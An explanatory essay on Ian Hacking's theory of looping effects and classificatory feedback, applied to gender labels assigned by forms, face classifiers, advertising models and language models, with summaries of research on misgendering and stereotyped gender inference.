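# Ian Hacking's looping effects and automated systems that label people by gender

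## Hacking's argument that classifications change the people they classify

Ian Hacking (1936–2023) was a Canadian philosopher of science who studied what happens to people when experts sort them into kinds. Unlike electrons, people can react to how they are classified. Someone who receives a diagnosis, or who recognises themselves in a description of a type of person, may begin to think and act differently. If enough people do so, the description no longer fits and the experts have to revise it. Hacking called this the looping effect and developed the idea mainly through psychiatric and medical examples. A newer question is whether it also occurs when official forms, face classifiers, advertising profiles and language models label people as male, female or something else.

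Software now does a good deal of the labelling of people by gender. Automatic gender recognition assigns a gender label from a face, body or voice. Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025), in *Fairness through Feedback*, list identity checks, content recommendation, advertising, healthcare and surveillance among its uses. Gender inference assigns the label from indirect data such as a name, a browsing record or a conversation. Some of this work is meant to protect people. Dong and Wang (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* that US law often forbids lenders and agencies such as the Internal Revenue Service to collect data on sex, so researchers who want to know whether an institution treats women worse than men may have to estimate who the women are.

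Software also differs from the psychiatrists in Hacking's examples in how it responds to the people it classifies. If an acquaintance mistakes someone's gender, that person can object and the acquaintance can reconsider. Quaresmini and Zanotti point out that current gender recognition systems do not allow for this, and that they treat gender as a single label, male or female, that cannot change over time. People may well react to such a category, but it is much less clear how their reaction could change it.

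### Terms for sex and gender

Sex refers to biological features such as chromosomes, hormones, reproductive organs and secondary sexual characteristics. Doctors or registrars usually record a newborn as female or male, and "sex assigned at birth" refers to that record. Intersex people have features that do not fully match those typical of either sex. Quaresmini and Zanotti quote the World Health Organization's definition of gender as the socially constructed characteristics of women, men, girls and boys, including norms, behaviours and roles, which vary between societies and over time. Gender expression is how a person dresses, behaves and presents to others.

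Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, both, neither or something else. A transgender person's gender identity differs from the sex recorded at birth, while a cisgender person's matches it. Non-binary people do not identify simply as a man or a woman. Misgendering means labelling or addressing someone by a gender they do not identify with.

Scholars disagree about which of these things the words "man" and "woman" properly name. Quaresmini and Zanotti hold that gender is a question of self-identification. Dong and Wang cite philosophers and sociologists who have defined womanhood as a social position, as a performance, or as something people accomplish in everyday interaction. They also observe that ordinary usage in dominant cultures mostly follows bodily sex. Researchers can study looping without settling this dispute, but they need to know which label a person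 received, which one that person would have chosen, and what each party did next.

### Making up people

Hacking coined the phrase "making up people" for a 1983 talk at Stanford, published in 1986, and his paper "The looping effects of human kinds" followed in 1995. His fullest general statement is *Kinds of People* (Hacking, 2007), a British Academy lecture given in April 2006. *Kinds of People* applies the phrase "making up people" to cases in which scientists introduce a category and a kind of person comes into existence with it, in the sense that people can now think of themselves, and live, as someone of that kind. In the looping effect, a classification changes the people it covers, and those changes in turn affect the classification. People being studied are therefore a moving target, because the investigation changes them, although investigators think of a kind of person as a fixed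 target with definite properties.

Hacking's 1995 paper describes the loop most explicitly, in a passage that the philosopher Jonathan Tsou quotes in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People* (2025). New sorting and theorising change how the classified people see themselves and behave. These changes "demand revisions of the classification and theories", and the revised classification then changes people again, "loop upon loop".

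Hacking regarded this as a version of nominalism, the view that kinds exist because we name and group things. Earlier nominalists in the British tradition had treated the names as static. Hacking called his own version dynamic because it concerned how names and people affect each other over time. He found a predecessor in Nietzsche, who wrote that far more depends on what things are called than on what they are. Nietzsche's aphorism suggests that names work by themselves, but Hacking thought a name has very little effect without people and organisations around it.

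He therefore analysed each case through five interacting elements: the classification, the people it covers, the institutions, the knowledge and the experts. He used "institutions" to mean established organisations, not customs, and "knowledge" to mean whatever experts teach and the public comes to believe about the kind of person in question, whether or not it is true. He called the framework banal, but it is useful for stopping philosophers from writing as though only words and people were involved. He did not expect it to yield a law, because he saw "no reason to suppose that we shall ever tell two identical stories" of making up people. He applied it to kinds that the human sciences study, and set aside sex, race and gender as categories that have always been with us and that other scholars had already examined closely.

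### Multiple personality

Hacking started from the case of multiple personality, which American psychiatrists then classified as a disorder. Around 1970 a few sensational patients appeared, resembling cases that doctors had discussed a century before and then largely forgotten, and a few psychiatrists began to make the diagnosis. More unhappy people then developed the symptoms, at first the expected ones and later stranger ones. Early patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was seventeen. The higher number became part of the standard picture of the disorder, and therapists began drawing out more personalities as part of the treatment.

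The institutions included clinics, an international society for the study of multiple personality, weekend training courses for therapists (Hacking attended some) and afternoon television, where Oprah Winfrey and Geraldo Rivera gave the subject a large audience. The knowledge included the supposed facts that early sexual abuse causes the condition and that five per cent of the population has it. Hacking thought the causal theory primitive, but he counted it as knowledge in his sense because mistaken beliefs affect people as much as correct ones do. Patients who learned that abuse was the cause then retrieved memories of abuse. The experts were the psychiatrists and therapists who produced these claims, vouched for them and treated patients based on them.

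In time, people diagnosed with multiple personality began to socialize as a group. Hacking had said in 1983 that there could never be "split bars" for multiples as there were gay bars, but in 1991 he visited one. Much of the psychiatric profession rejected the diagnosis. Hacking recalls a doctor in Ontario who would ask a self-declared multiple for her health insurance card, which had one name and one photograph, and tell her that this was the person he was treating. Hacking thought that a patient persuaded by this doctor would very probably have become a different kind of person from one whose doctor accepted the diagnosis. Psychiatrists later renamed the condition dissociative identity disorder and stopped expecting patients to have several distinct personalities, and patients stopped presenting with them.

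Hacking's account of multiple personality is a historical reconstruction by a well-placed observer. It gives dates, a direction of change and a believable mechanism, but it has no comparison group. The therapists who counted the personalities were also eliciting them, so the rise from three to seventeen could reflect changes in the patients, in the questioning or in both. Hacking would probably have replied that the two cannot be separated, since patients and therapists were shaping each other in the consulting room. That reply is reasonable for psychiatry, but a face classifier does not have repeated conversations with the people it labels. Hacking also conceded that the case was an easy one. He classed multiple personality among the "transient mental illnesses", which exist only at a certain time and place, and outsiders already suspect that such illnesses are not quite real.

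### What comes into existence

The claim that a classification creates people sounds either magical or trivial, so Hacking clarified what he meant by distinguishing two sentences. Sentence A reads, "There were no multiple personalities in 1955; there were many in 1985." Sentence B begins, "In 1955 this was not a way to be a person", and continues that people did not then experience themselves or deal with their friends, families, employers and counsellors in this way, but by 1985 they did.

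Hacking thought both sentences were true of multiple personality, but he rested his argument on B alone because A provokes a dispute about whether the disorder is real. Believers in the diagnosis deny A because they think people with several personalities existed in 1955 but went undiagnosed. Sceptics deny it because they think there were no genuine multiples in 1985 either. Both camps could accept B, which is about how people understood themselves and lived with others, not about any underlying condition. *Kinds of People* (2006), the text put online two days after the lecture, included a third sentence, C, which the printed lecture omits. According to C, multiple personality "as a kind of person" did not exist in 1955 but did in 1985. Hacking thought C was true too, but felt that it relied too heavily on the obscure notion of a kind of person, and he offered B as an explanation of what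 C meant.

The difference between A and B matters more in his second main example, the "high-functioning autist". This expression was current in 2006, but many clinicians and autistic people now avoid it. The psychiatrist Leo Kanner introduced the diagnosis of infantile autism in 1943, and for about thirty years it covered a rare, narrowly defined childhood condition. Some children with the diagnosis grew into adults who had full or nearly full command of language, had acquired social skills, and kept certain eccentricities, some disadvantageous and some possibly useful. The animal scientist Temple Grandin is the best known. Nobody could have understood themselves as an adult of this kind before 1943, because one first had to receive the diagnosis and then partly grow out of it. These adults changed what autism meant. Other adults then recognised themselves in the description, though they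 had never been diagnosed and had had easier childhoods. Hacking gives their reaction as "That's me!", and the class expanded rapidly.

Sentence A is plainly false here. Hacking found it almost as absurd as saying that infantile autism did not exist before Kanner named it. He called B "plausible enough" in the printed lecture, but in *Making Up People*, a shorter version published in the London Review of Books in August 2006, he wrote that he believed it to be true. Because B can be true when A is false, he could extend the argument from a discredited diagnosis to a condition that almost certainly has a neurological basis.

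Autism is the case in which the people changed the concept, and Hacking calls it a looping effect. But he gives little support for the first half of the loop, in which the classification changes the people. He says that the children "somewhat mysteriously" recovered, and he does not claim that the diagnosis caused them to. The diagnosis could have led to their recovery by giving them access to behavioural therapy, which children normally receive after a diagnosis and which he regarded as the only treatment known to help. But he does not make that connection when he describes the loop. The later step, in which undiagnosed adults read about the category and saw themselves in it, is much better evidence that a classification changes people.

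An early survey in Camberwell, London, found about 4.5 autistic children per 10,000, and by 2006 some counts were more than ten times that rate. Hacking attributed part of the growth to teachers and doctors who had learned to look for autism, and part to the move from a short list of core symptoms to a wide "spectrum". A larger count can therefore come from a change in the people, in the counting or in the definition, so it does not show by itself that the people changed. Changes in statistics on gender categories can have the same three causes.

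### Ten engines

Hacking listed ten "engines" that produce new kinds of people, each phrased as an instruction. The first seven drive the human sciences: count, quantify, create norms, correlate, medicalise, biologise and geneticise. Researchers follow these instructions to discover facts, and Hacking did not doubt that they often succeed, but they also make up people as a side effect. The other three are normalise, which concerns control, bureaucratise, which concerns administration, and "reclaim our identity", which is resistance by the people experts have studied.

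Even counting, which looks the most harmless of the ten, depends on categories, since a census needs them before it can produce totals. Hacking suggests that when officials start to count a new kind of person, they may create a kind that had not been conscious of itself before. Quantities then produce further categories. In 1998 the World Health Organization and various national bodies defined "overweight" as a body mass index above 25 and "obese" as one above 30, which gave two kinds of people an official boundary.

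Norms set the standard from which some people then deviate. By Hacking's account, when psychologists first gave intelligence tests to women, the women scored higher than men, with an average of about 105, and the testers changed the questions until the women's average was also 100. The women themselves had not changed. People in charge of a classification can likewise revise a gender category, so a new definition may not reflect any earlier change in the people it covers.

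Bureaucracy comes closest to the official form. School systems in prosperous countries identify children with developmental difficulties and assign them to special services. Staff regard their criteria as an objective way to find the children who need help, but the criteria also determine what counts as being autistic for the school's purposes. Hacking describes this as an ongoing feedback effect and, unlike most writers on the subject, stresses the good that such systems do. He tells a similar story about the Persian empire under Darius and Xerxes, whose officers sorted subject populations for tribute and recruitment. He suggests that some of these populations became peoples only after officials had classified, organised and taxed them, and that individuals eventually came to identify themselves by the official category. He presents this as something "we can well imagine", so it illustrates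 his argument but is not evidence for it.

In the tenth engine, the people classified act on the classification, and Hacking thought this produced many looping effects. His standard example is homosexuality. Doctors medicalised it from the late nineteenth century, as legal institutions became active in punishing it, and the gay pride movement and its predecessors later gave homosexuals back control of the categories applied to them. In 2006 he saw the beginnings of something similar among autistic adults who talked of a liberation front and among organisations of heavy people.

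Loops can also occur without any science or expert measurement. Hacking's example is the slang pair "hip" and "square" in white middle-class America. People at risk of being called square tried hard to be hip, hip people changed their ways to avoid being associated with them, and soon neither word applied to the same people as before.

### Acting under a description

To explain how a description could change what a person does, Hacking drew on the British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe. In her book *Intention* (1957), Anscombe argued that an action is intentional only under some descriptions of it. For example, a man moving a handle up and down is pumping water, contracting certain muscles and tapping out a rhythm. He can say why he is pumping water, but he may be surprised to hear that he is contracting those muscles. This single action is intentional under the description "pumping water"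 but not under the others.

Hacking added that people can act intentionally only under descriptions they have, and that they get most of these descriptions from the society around them, including its doctors, psychologists and journalists. A new description therefore makes it possible to do something on purpose that nobody could have done on purpose before, even if the bodily movements are the same. Since people understand themselves largely through what they do and why, new descriptions also create new ways to be a person. A child who pushes another in the playground may say that he was provoked, or that he wanted to show who was boss. Now that ADHD is a diagnosis, he may also say that he did it because he has ADHD, and a child who regularly explains himself this way understands in a new way what sort of child he is.

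The argument also applies to forms. Before a passport application has a third box for gender, an applicant can leave the question blank or write a protest in the margin. Once the box exists, the same applicant can intentionally register as something other than male or female. Anscombe's analysis cannot answer the empirical questions of whether many applicants will do so and whether it changes how they live. It shows how a classification could change someone, but only through descriptions that the person knows about. A label in an advertising database that the person never sees gives them no new description under which to act.

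### Feedback without a loop

The most useful criticism of Hacking for present purposes is a distinction. Tsou accepts that classifications change people and calls this classificatory feedback: the experience or behaviour of the people classified alters because of the classification. A looping effect requires in addition that these alterations make it necessary to revise the classification. In Tsou's view Hacking ran the two together. He reconstructs the argument in four steps:

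1. People are aware of how others classify them and respond to it.
2. Classifications in the human sciences therefore change the people they cover.
3. Experts must revise the classifications to keep up with those changes.
4. The objects of the human sciences are therefore unstable.

Tsou grants the first two steps but denies that the third follows from them. His clearest counterexample is HIV. A positive test will change someone's life, and the person may feel stress or stigma, but doctors do not have to redefine HIV as a result, because the diagnosis is based on a virus that is unaffected by how patients feel about it. Tsou argues that a loop occurs only if a classification changes a significant number of people in the same way, so that the criteria or the stereotype no longer fit them. If people all react to a label differently, experts have nothing in particular to revise, however much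 feedback there is.

Depression lies somewhere in between. A large cross-cultural study from 1983 found a shared core of signs, including sadness, lack of energy and feelings of worthlessness. The typical presentation still varies, with bodily complaints such as headaches and dizziness more common in China and guilt more common in Western countries. Tsou takes this as evidence that loops can create subtypes of a condition while its core stays the same. The inference seems a little hasty, since cultures differ in many ways besides their diagnostic labels, but loops could still have this effect.

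Hacking has a partial defence. Tsou's objection is strongest against the claim that every classification in the human sciences loops, and Tsou himself allows that Hacking's 1995 paper can be read as claiming only that some do. By 2007 Hacking had also given up the idea that "interactive kinds" form a distinct class. But several of his later statements are general, and the gap Tsou identifies remains however one reads them. Tsou accepts that loops exist, with hysteria and multiple personality as examples, but he concludes that one has to establish each loop case by case.

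Dividing the circle into five links helps to do that for gender labels. This division draws on Hacking and Tsou, but neither of them proposed it.

1. A person, an organisation or a piece of software assigns someone a label.
2. Others treat that person differently because of it.
3. The person learns of the label.
4. The person changes, in self-understanding or in behaviour.
5. Those responsible for the category revise it, its criteria or the data used to train the software, because the people have changed.

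Classificatory feedback requires the first and fourth links and some route between them, which in Hacking's examples usually runs through the third. A case is a looping effect only if it reaches the fifth link. According to Hacking, multiple personality has all five links. HIV reaches the fourth link but not the fifth, so it is not a looping effect.

The word "because" matters in the fifth link, since classifications also change for other reasons. As Tsou notes, experts also revise them when they make new findings or adopt a new system, and the intelligence testers rewrote their questions to suit a norm. Suppose a company withdraws the gender label from its face classifier. If it did so because people the classifier had mislabelled came to see themselves differently and campaigned against the label, the loop is complete. If it did so because its lawyers were worried about a new privacy statute,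 there was no loop. Both changes would look the same in the product's documentation, so showing that a loop occurred also requires some account of who asked for the revision and why.

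## How forms and software assign a gender

Forms, face classifiers, systems that infer gender from names and browsing, and language models can all assign a label, which is the first of the five links. They differ in whether people can see their label, who chose the possible labels, and what counts as evidence for each label.

### Forms

Whoever designs a gender question decides what to call the field, which answers to accept, whether people can skip it and how the database will store the reply. People filling in the form can see all of these except how the reply is stored. Suppose a clinic's form offers "female", "male" and "prefer not to say", while the database column holds F, M or nothing. A non-binary patient who declines to say, a woman who values her privacy and a man whose paper form a clerk forgot to type up are all stored as the same empty cell. Anyone who later counts the clinic's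 patients by gender cannot tell these three apart. If the clinic makes the question compulsory and drops the third answer, the non-binary patient has to give a false one, and nothing in the database marks it as false.

Social media companies have given users and advertisers different gender categories. In the summer of 2015, Rena Bivens and Oliver Haimson went through the ten most popular English-language platforms twice, once as a new user opening an account and once as an advertiser creating an ad. They left fields blank to find out which were compulsory. Facebook, Google+ and Pinterest let users describe their gender in their own words on their profile pages, while Twitter and LinkedIn did not ask about gender at all. Yet all ten platforms let advertisers choose an audience by gender. Besides selecting everyone, advertisers could choose male, female and, on five of the platforms, "unspecified".

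Bivens and Haimson also describe how Facebook reduced many genders to a few, drawing on Bivens's earlier study of its software. A user could type anything into the gender field but also had to choose a pronoun from "his", "her" and "them", and the database stored a gender based on that pronoun. If someone entered "gender questioning" and chose the feminine pronoun, the database returned "female" to other software that requested the user's gender. On Google+, users who chose "their" did not appear in the gender categories shown to advertisers. Bivens, citing an interview with Facebook, attributed the company's caution to a wish not to "break the system" for the advertisers, marketers and developers who relied on the old values.

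Google+ has since closed and platforms have revised their gender options, so these details are historical. They still matter for looping because a platform can classify the same person in two ways. If users persuade it to change the options on the profile page, the classification that advertisers use may not change.

### Face classifiers

A face classifier assigns a gender from an image, without an answer from anyone. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) write that developers are building human characteristics such as age, race and gender into computer systems "without 'user' input". Quaresmini and Zanotti describe four steps. The software finds the face in an image and crops it, evens out size, alignment and lighting, extracts features, and classifies the result. The features are often the positions of key points on the face, though some systems analyse the texture and brightness of the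 whole image.

Somebody has to label examples before a classifier can learn to assign a gender. Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, quotes a paper in which researchers labelled an existing set of photographs male or female by hand. The "correct" answer in such a dataset is the labeller's judgement of a picture. In another paper, researchers reviewing their program's mistakes found a photograph tagged as female and wrote that "we suspect it is a man in a wig". They may have been right, but they were judging by appearance, and Keyes objects that they did not consider that the person might be trans.

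During training, the program compares its output with these labels and adjusts itself to reduce the disagreements. In a simple classifier, each feature has a weight, and the program adds up the weighted features to get a number *z*, which it converts into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). If the developers coded female as 1, a *z* of 2 gives a score of 0.88, a *z* of 0 gives 0.5 and a *z* of −2 gives 0.12. The program then compares the score with a threshold, commonly 0.5, to choose a label. At that threshold, it labels a face "female" whether the score is 0.51 or 0.99.

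A score of 0.88 for "female" means that, on the features the model uses, the face is more like the training images labelled female than those labelled male. It does not measure how feminine someone is, and it cannot show how they identify. The score for "male" is 1 minus the score for "female", so no face can score low on both. Keyes quotes a study of social media users that cited the software's average confidence of 95.22% as evidence that its gender labels were reliable. Keyes points out that this figure shows only that the results are consistent with the software's own definition of gender.

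The threshold is also a choice. A report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also quoted by Keyes, warned that if a system controlling access to a building mistook a man for a woman, it might allow "suspicious or threatening activity". An operator with this concern could raise the threshold for "female" from 0.5 to 0.8. The system would then label some of the same faces differently, mistaking fewer men for women but more women for men.

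It is also unclear which features determine the label. Quaresmini and Zanotti report that hairstyle seems to play a large part, even in systems that are supposed to analyse only the face. If so, the same person could get a different label after a haircut.

### What researchers assumed about gender

Keyes studied how the people building these systems understood gender. Keyes searched the archives of seven leading publications and conferences in pattern recognition and found 58 relevant papers, published between 1995 and 2017. Twenty-eight were mainly about recognising gender, and the other 30 used gender recognition to test a more general technique. Keyes read each paper for signs that it treated gender as binary, unchangeable or based on physical features.

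Of the 58 papers, 55 (94.8%) treated gender as binary, 42 (72.4%) as unchangeable and 35 (60.3%) as physical. Among the papers mainly about gender, 82.1% treated it as physical. Most of the papers that did not treat gender as unchangeable never discussed whether it could change, and some of those that did not rely on anatomy relied on lipstick or goatees. The lower percentages therefore do not show that the remaining researchers held a more flexible view.

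The figure for binary gender is the most secure, since a paper that sorts faces into two classes has to name them. The figure for unchangeable gender depends more on interpretation. One paper described gender, age and race as "biological traits", and Keyes took this to imply that people cannot alter them voluntarily. That is a reasonable reading, but whoever wrote the phrase may not have considered the question. The sample favours highly cited publications and stops in 2017, so it covers the research behind an earlier generation of products. Keyes doubted that including less prominent papers would have changed the result, because the papers in the sample were so uniform.

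The review also covered 12 papers in human-computer interaction that used gender recognition as a research tool, mostly to study social networks. None mentioned trans people or described the software's model of gender. One compared the software's labels with how people described themselves. Of 2,433 Twitter users whose profiles contained words such as "wife" or "mother", the software labelled 82% female, and of 2,033 whose profiles contained words such as "husband" or "dad", it labelled 86% male. This is a better test than the software's confidence scores, though it leaves out users whose profiles contained none of the listed words.

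### How a good average hides a complete failure

A classifier whose only labels are "man" and "woman" can have high overall accuracy while mislabeling everyone who is neither. Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera, and 9,900 of them are men or women. The classifier labels 98% of those 9,900 correctly, which is 9,702 people. It mislabels all of the other 100 because it has no correct label for them. Its overall accuracy is still 97.02%, less than one percentage point below its accuracy for men and women.

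Developers who tested the system only on men and women would report 98% accuracy and miss the failure. Even a classifier that never made a mistake about a man or a woman would be 99% accurate overall and still wrong about the same 100 people.

Adding a third label could even lower overall accuracy. If the new label correctly picks out 50 of the 100 but mislabels 99 men and women whom the old system had labelled correctly, the total falls to 9,653 correct labels, or 96.53%. A team judged on overall accuracy would then have a reason to go back to two labels. The example is more favourable than reality in one respect, because it spreads the errors evenly among men and women, whereas measured error rates for real systems differ widely between groups.

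### Names and browsing records

Software can infer gender from a first name by looking it up in a list of people whose sex or gender someone has already recorded. If 970 of the 1,000 people called Maria on the list are women, the software gives the next Maria a score of 0.97 and, because that is above a set threshold, the label "female". Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany, so an Italian man called Andrea who applies for a job in Berlin may get the wrong label even if the software uses an accurate German list.

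Browsing provides many clues to a person's gender, each of them weak. Quantcast, a company that measures website audiences, says it combines direct measurement with statistical models to work out the gender, age, income and education of a site's visitors. According to a post on The Society Pages, a sociology website, Twitter told advertisers that it could infer gender from "signals" such as a user's profile name and the accounts they followed, but gave users no way to state their gender themselves.

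Companies that infer gender from browsing typically start with people whose gender they already have on record, perhaps from a survey or a registration form. They fit a model to the differences in how often the men and women in this group visit particular sites, then use it to score everyone else by how closely their browsing matches each group's. A face classifier works in much the same way, but browsing habits change faster than faces, and companies can refit their models to keep up. Suppose that people labelled "male" start visiting a baking site in large numbers. At the next update, a visit to that site may count towards "male", and some of its regular readers may switch from "female" to "male" even though their own habits haven't changed.

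In *A New Algorithmic Identity* (2011), the media scholar John Cheney-Lippold described how marketing and web analytics companies infer people's identity categories largely from their web-surfing habits. An algorithm that labels a user male can also "develop what 'male' may come to be defined as online". "Male" then covers whatever behaviour correlates with the profiles the system already counts as male. Robin James, in a 2014 essay on The Society Pages, calls this definition circular and regards the circularity as deliberate, because it lets the system follow people's habits as they shift. In James's example, an interest in the cartoon *My Little Pony* may point to a young girl in one profile and to a "Brony", an adult male fan of the show, in another.

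This revision does not by itself establish the fifth link, because the criteria for a category change with the behaviour of the people in it, whether or not the label influenced that behaviour. If men took up baking because of a television series, the model would change in the same way. Whether hidden labels do steer people is a separate question, and Cheney-Lippold's wider theory of control depends on the answer. The revision is also limited, because a two-label system still has to give every user one of the same two labels, however much the statistical profile of "male" changes.

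People can sometimes see the gender that software has assigned them. In Nautilus' *Google Thought I Was a Man* (2017), a writer recalls that Google's new privacy policy, announced in January 2012, prompted many users to check their "ad preferences". The page listed interests that Google had inferred from their use of the web, along with an age range and a gender, which was wrong in the writer's case. Bivens and Haimson found that Twitter users had no direct access to the gender inferred for them.

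### Conversations with language models

A chatbot may have no gender field, and its developers may not have trained it to classify anyone. Its language model writes a reply by predicting likely words from the conversation so far, and a topic or phrase associated with women or men in its training data can shift those predictions. This makes it hard to tell whether the model has assigned the user a gender at all. Researchers can ask it for the user's gender, compare its replies to different users, or examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

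Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, did all of these with three fairly small models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. They used templates to build 14,000 conversations covering gender, age, race and social class. A simulated user introduced themselves, sometimes stating their group, and then asked for advice over six rounds about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some topics were neutral and others were stereotypically associated with a particular group. The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a user's group from the model's activations.

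When users had not stated their gender, stereotyped topics moved the probes' output towards the matching gender in Gemma and Llama. But when asked questions such as "What is my gender?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. A user who asked would probably have concluded that the chatbot had not assigned them a gender.

Even when users stated their gender, the probe for Llama indicated the wrong one in up to 38.6% of cases if they then brought up topics associated with another gender. Gemma also mentioned the gender associated with those topics more often when users asked for advice or a piece of writing in which their gender was relevant. The increase ranged from 7.8% to 26.3% of answers, depending on the genders involved.

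A probe can find information in a model that does not affect the model's output. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested for such an effect by giving five models pairs of conversations that differed only in whether they contained cues associated with a race, gender or age group, then asking for five film recommendations. Cues associated with Black users and with children shifted the recommendations in every model, while gender cues did so only in some. The researchers then identified the direction in which activations differed between cued and neutral conversations, and removed it while the model was running. In one test on Mistral, removing the gender direction cut the share of gender-stereotyped films by about 17 percentage points and left race-stereotyped films almost unchanged. The two effects were less clearly separated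 in other models.

This is good evidence that the internal difference affects the recommendations. But Yan and colleagues do not claim that the model first infers who the user is. A user who mentions ballet may get films about dancing because of the ballet, without the model ever representing the user as a woman. In terms of the five links, people would then be treated differently without having been labelled.

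Evidence from real conversations supports this caution. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) took thousands of conversations by people who had reported their own gender and asked a large model, Kimi K2.6, to infer each person's gender from a single conversation. It scored 58.6 on a scale where 100 is perfect and always guessing the most common group scores 49.8, and it guessed "male" too often. They also had three other models answer questions, added to the end of the conversations, about what salary to ask for. The average recommendations for men and women differed by about $100, while individual conversations could move the figure by as much as $20,000. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice much better than the user's gender did.

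A longer record reveals more about a person's gender. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated their gender or other demographic details, and asked Llama 3.3 to infer gender from the rest. It scored 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.52 for always guessing the larger group. It identified 89% of the men but only half of the women because, as its written explanations show, it treated questions about Linux, software engineering and finance as signs that the user was a man.

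Zaman and Garimella also report that when the model got someone's gender right, it had typically settled on the answer within the first 5% of the history. That figure overstates how quickly the model infers gender, because a model that starts by guessing "male" is right about most men immediately. For women, the typical figure was 20%. The study explicitly told the model to infer gender, so it shows what a company could extract from its logs, but not that ChatGPT makes the same inference when someone asks for help with a spreadsheet.

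Chatbots that accept speech can also infer gender from the user's voice. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) tested eight such models, most of which could tell male from female voices accurately. When instructed to tailor their answers to the speaker, for example by choosing between a men's and a women's version of the same razor, most did badly until the researchers supplied the speaker's gender in writing. The written label improved the choice of razor but also increased stereotyping on questions where gender was irrelevant. Much of the stereotyping remained when the researchers replaced the recording with a transcript, so it came from the underlying text model rather than the voice. Recognising a speaker's gender, using it when asked and replying in stereotypes are therefore partly separate behaviours, and a model can stereotype without recognising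 the speaker's gender.

### Who uses the labels

The clearest case is advertising, where platforms use gender labels to sell audiences and audience-measurement companies use them to describe who visits a site. Chatbot conversations may become another source of these labels, as Zaman and Garimella note that chatbot operators are introducing sponsored placements and behavioural targeting. Among the 212 Indian volunteers whose different records they could compare, Llama inferred gender about as well from ChatGPT histories (0.88) as from Google searches (0.90). Both scores overstate how well the model infers gender, since 174 of the 212 were men.

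Quaresmini and Zanotti report that companies selling face analysis now offer gender classification as a standard feature. They add that healthcare systems may use the label to estimate someone's risk of a disease, and that it may influence how an employer evaluates a job applicant. Social scientists use face classifiers to compare how men and women behave online. Auditors estimate gender to check institutions for discrimination, a use that Dong and Wang defend.

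Other uses were still proposals or prototypes when Keyes reviewed them in 2018. Shops had begun testing gender recognition to count customers and recommend products. Researchers had suggested billboards that would show cars to men and dresses to women. They had also suggested cameras at bathroom and changing room doors that would alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender went in. A trans man could guess how the system had classified him if the billboard switched to dresses as he approached, or he might learn it from a security guard at the bathroom door.

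## Whether gender is the sort of category that loops

Most of Hacking's examples have a known beginning. Nobody could be diagnosed with infantile autism before 1943, so a historian can compare life before and after the category was introduced. "Woman" and "man" have no such date, which is close to the reason Hacking gave for leaving them out of *Kinds of People*. He wrote that sex, race and gender are among the kinds that have "been with us always".

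Nearly all of Hacking's reasoning concerns race. Carvings at Persepolis show twenty-three of the peoples Xerxes ruled, each bringing its own tribute, whereas the science of race began only around 1800. Because ideas of race came before the science and will probably outlast it, Hacking considered race science "a mere moment in an unending history". He wanted to study classifications that the sciences create or transform, so race fell outside his subject. He mentioned sex only in asides. He noted "a welter of sex sciences" in his own time, but thought that ideas of sex, like ideas of race, were far more entrenched than any science. He offered no argument about gender as distinct from sex.

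This explains what Hacking chose to write about, but he did not claim that old categories cannot loop. In the same passage he imagines the craftsmen of a subject people making finer goods each year for the Persian king until the stereotype of their people changes, and he calls this "a benign example of the looping effect". He describes Black Power in similar terms, as an attempt to change both how black people saw themselves and what the powerful believed about them. The age of a category still matters, because people are already classified by gender in families, law, language and clothing, and anyone who attributes a change to one label has many other possible causes to rule out.

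### Old names and newer categories

Hacking's wording could cover gender, because besides new kinds of people he included kinds with old names that "have acquired new meanings in the light of new knowledge". "Female" is an old name, but in an advertising database it can cover anyone whose browsing resembles that of women already on file, which is arguably a new meaning. But this is an awkward example of what Hacking meant by knowledge. The public learned from talk shows what a multiple personality was like, while hardly anyone outside an advertising company learns what its model associates with women.

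Sentence B, Hacking's claim that something "was not a way to be a person" at one date but was at a later one, gives a clearer result. It is plainly false of being a woman in 1955, but it could well be true of being non-binary, under that name and with matching pronouns and a box on official forms. Hacking found a model for this kind of claim in Michel Foucault's review of a book on Greek homosexuality. Men in ancient Athens had sex with men, under elaborate rules about which acts were acceptable, but on Foucault's account nobody there was "a homosexual" in the sense of a distinct kind of person. Similarly, one can believe that people in many earlier societies lived as neither men nor women and still hold that being non-binary is a recent way to be a person. The comparison shows that this position is coherent, but only historical evidence could show that it is correct.

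In *The Social Construction of What?*, Hacking (1999) calls gender "far too intense a topic" for a simple scheme and turns to an example he considers less controversial, the woman refugee. Women have always fled danger, but lawyers, activists, social workers and immigration officials made "woman refugee" a classification with consequences. In Canada, a woman might be deported without it. She therefore learns which characteristics she has to establish and how to live as a woman refugee, and in time she becomes that kind of person.

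The example is useful because it separates an old name, "woman", from a newer classification that contains it. But Hacking gives no evidence that the classification changed these women more than the flight, the detention centres and the new country did. A face classifier or a third box on a form also adds a newer classification to an old distinction, and its effects are also hard to separate from other causes.

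### The end of "interactive kinds"

Hacking originally concluded from looping that kinds of people could not be natural kinds, since people change in response to being classified. Philosophers call gold, electrons and tigers natural kinds, meaning roughly that the members of each resemble one another because of how nature works, so what scientists learn from some members holds for the rest. If Hacking was right, and if gender loops, generalisations about women and men would keep going out of date.

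Cooper (2004), in *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds*, points out that classifications change plants and animals too. Marijuana plants look different because the law classifies them as illegal and growers hide them in attics and wardrobes. Sheep and pigs change over generations because farmers breed from animals that judges have named "Best in Show". Hacking answered that feedback works differently in people because they become aware of how others describe and judge them. Cooper accepts this difference but doubts that it is deep. Only bacteria respond to antibiotics, yet nobody concludes from this that kinds of bacteria are not natural kinds.

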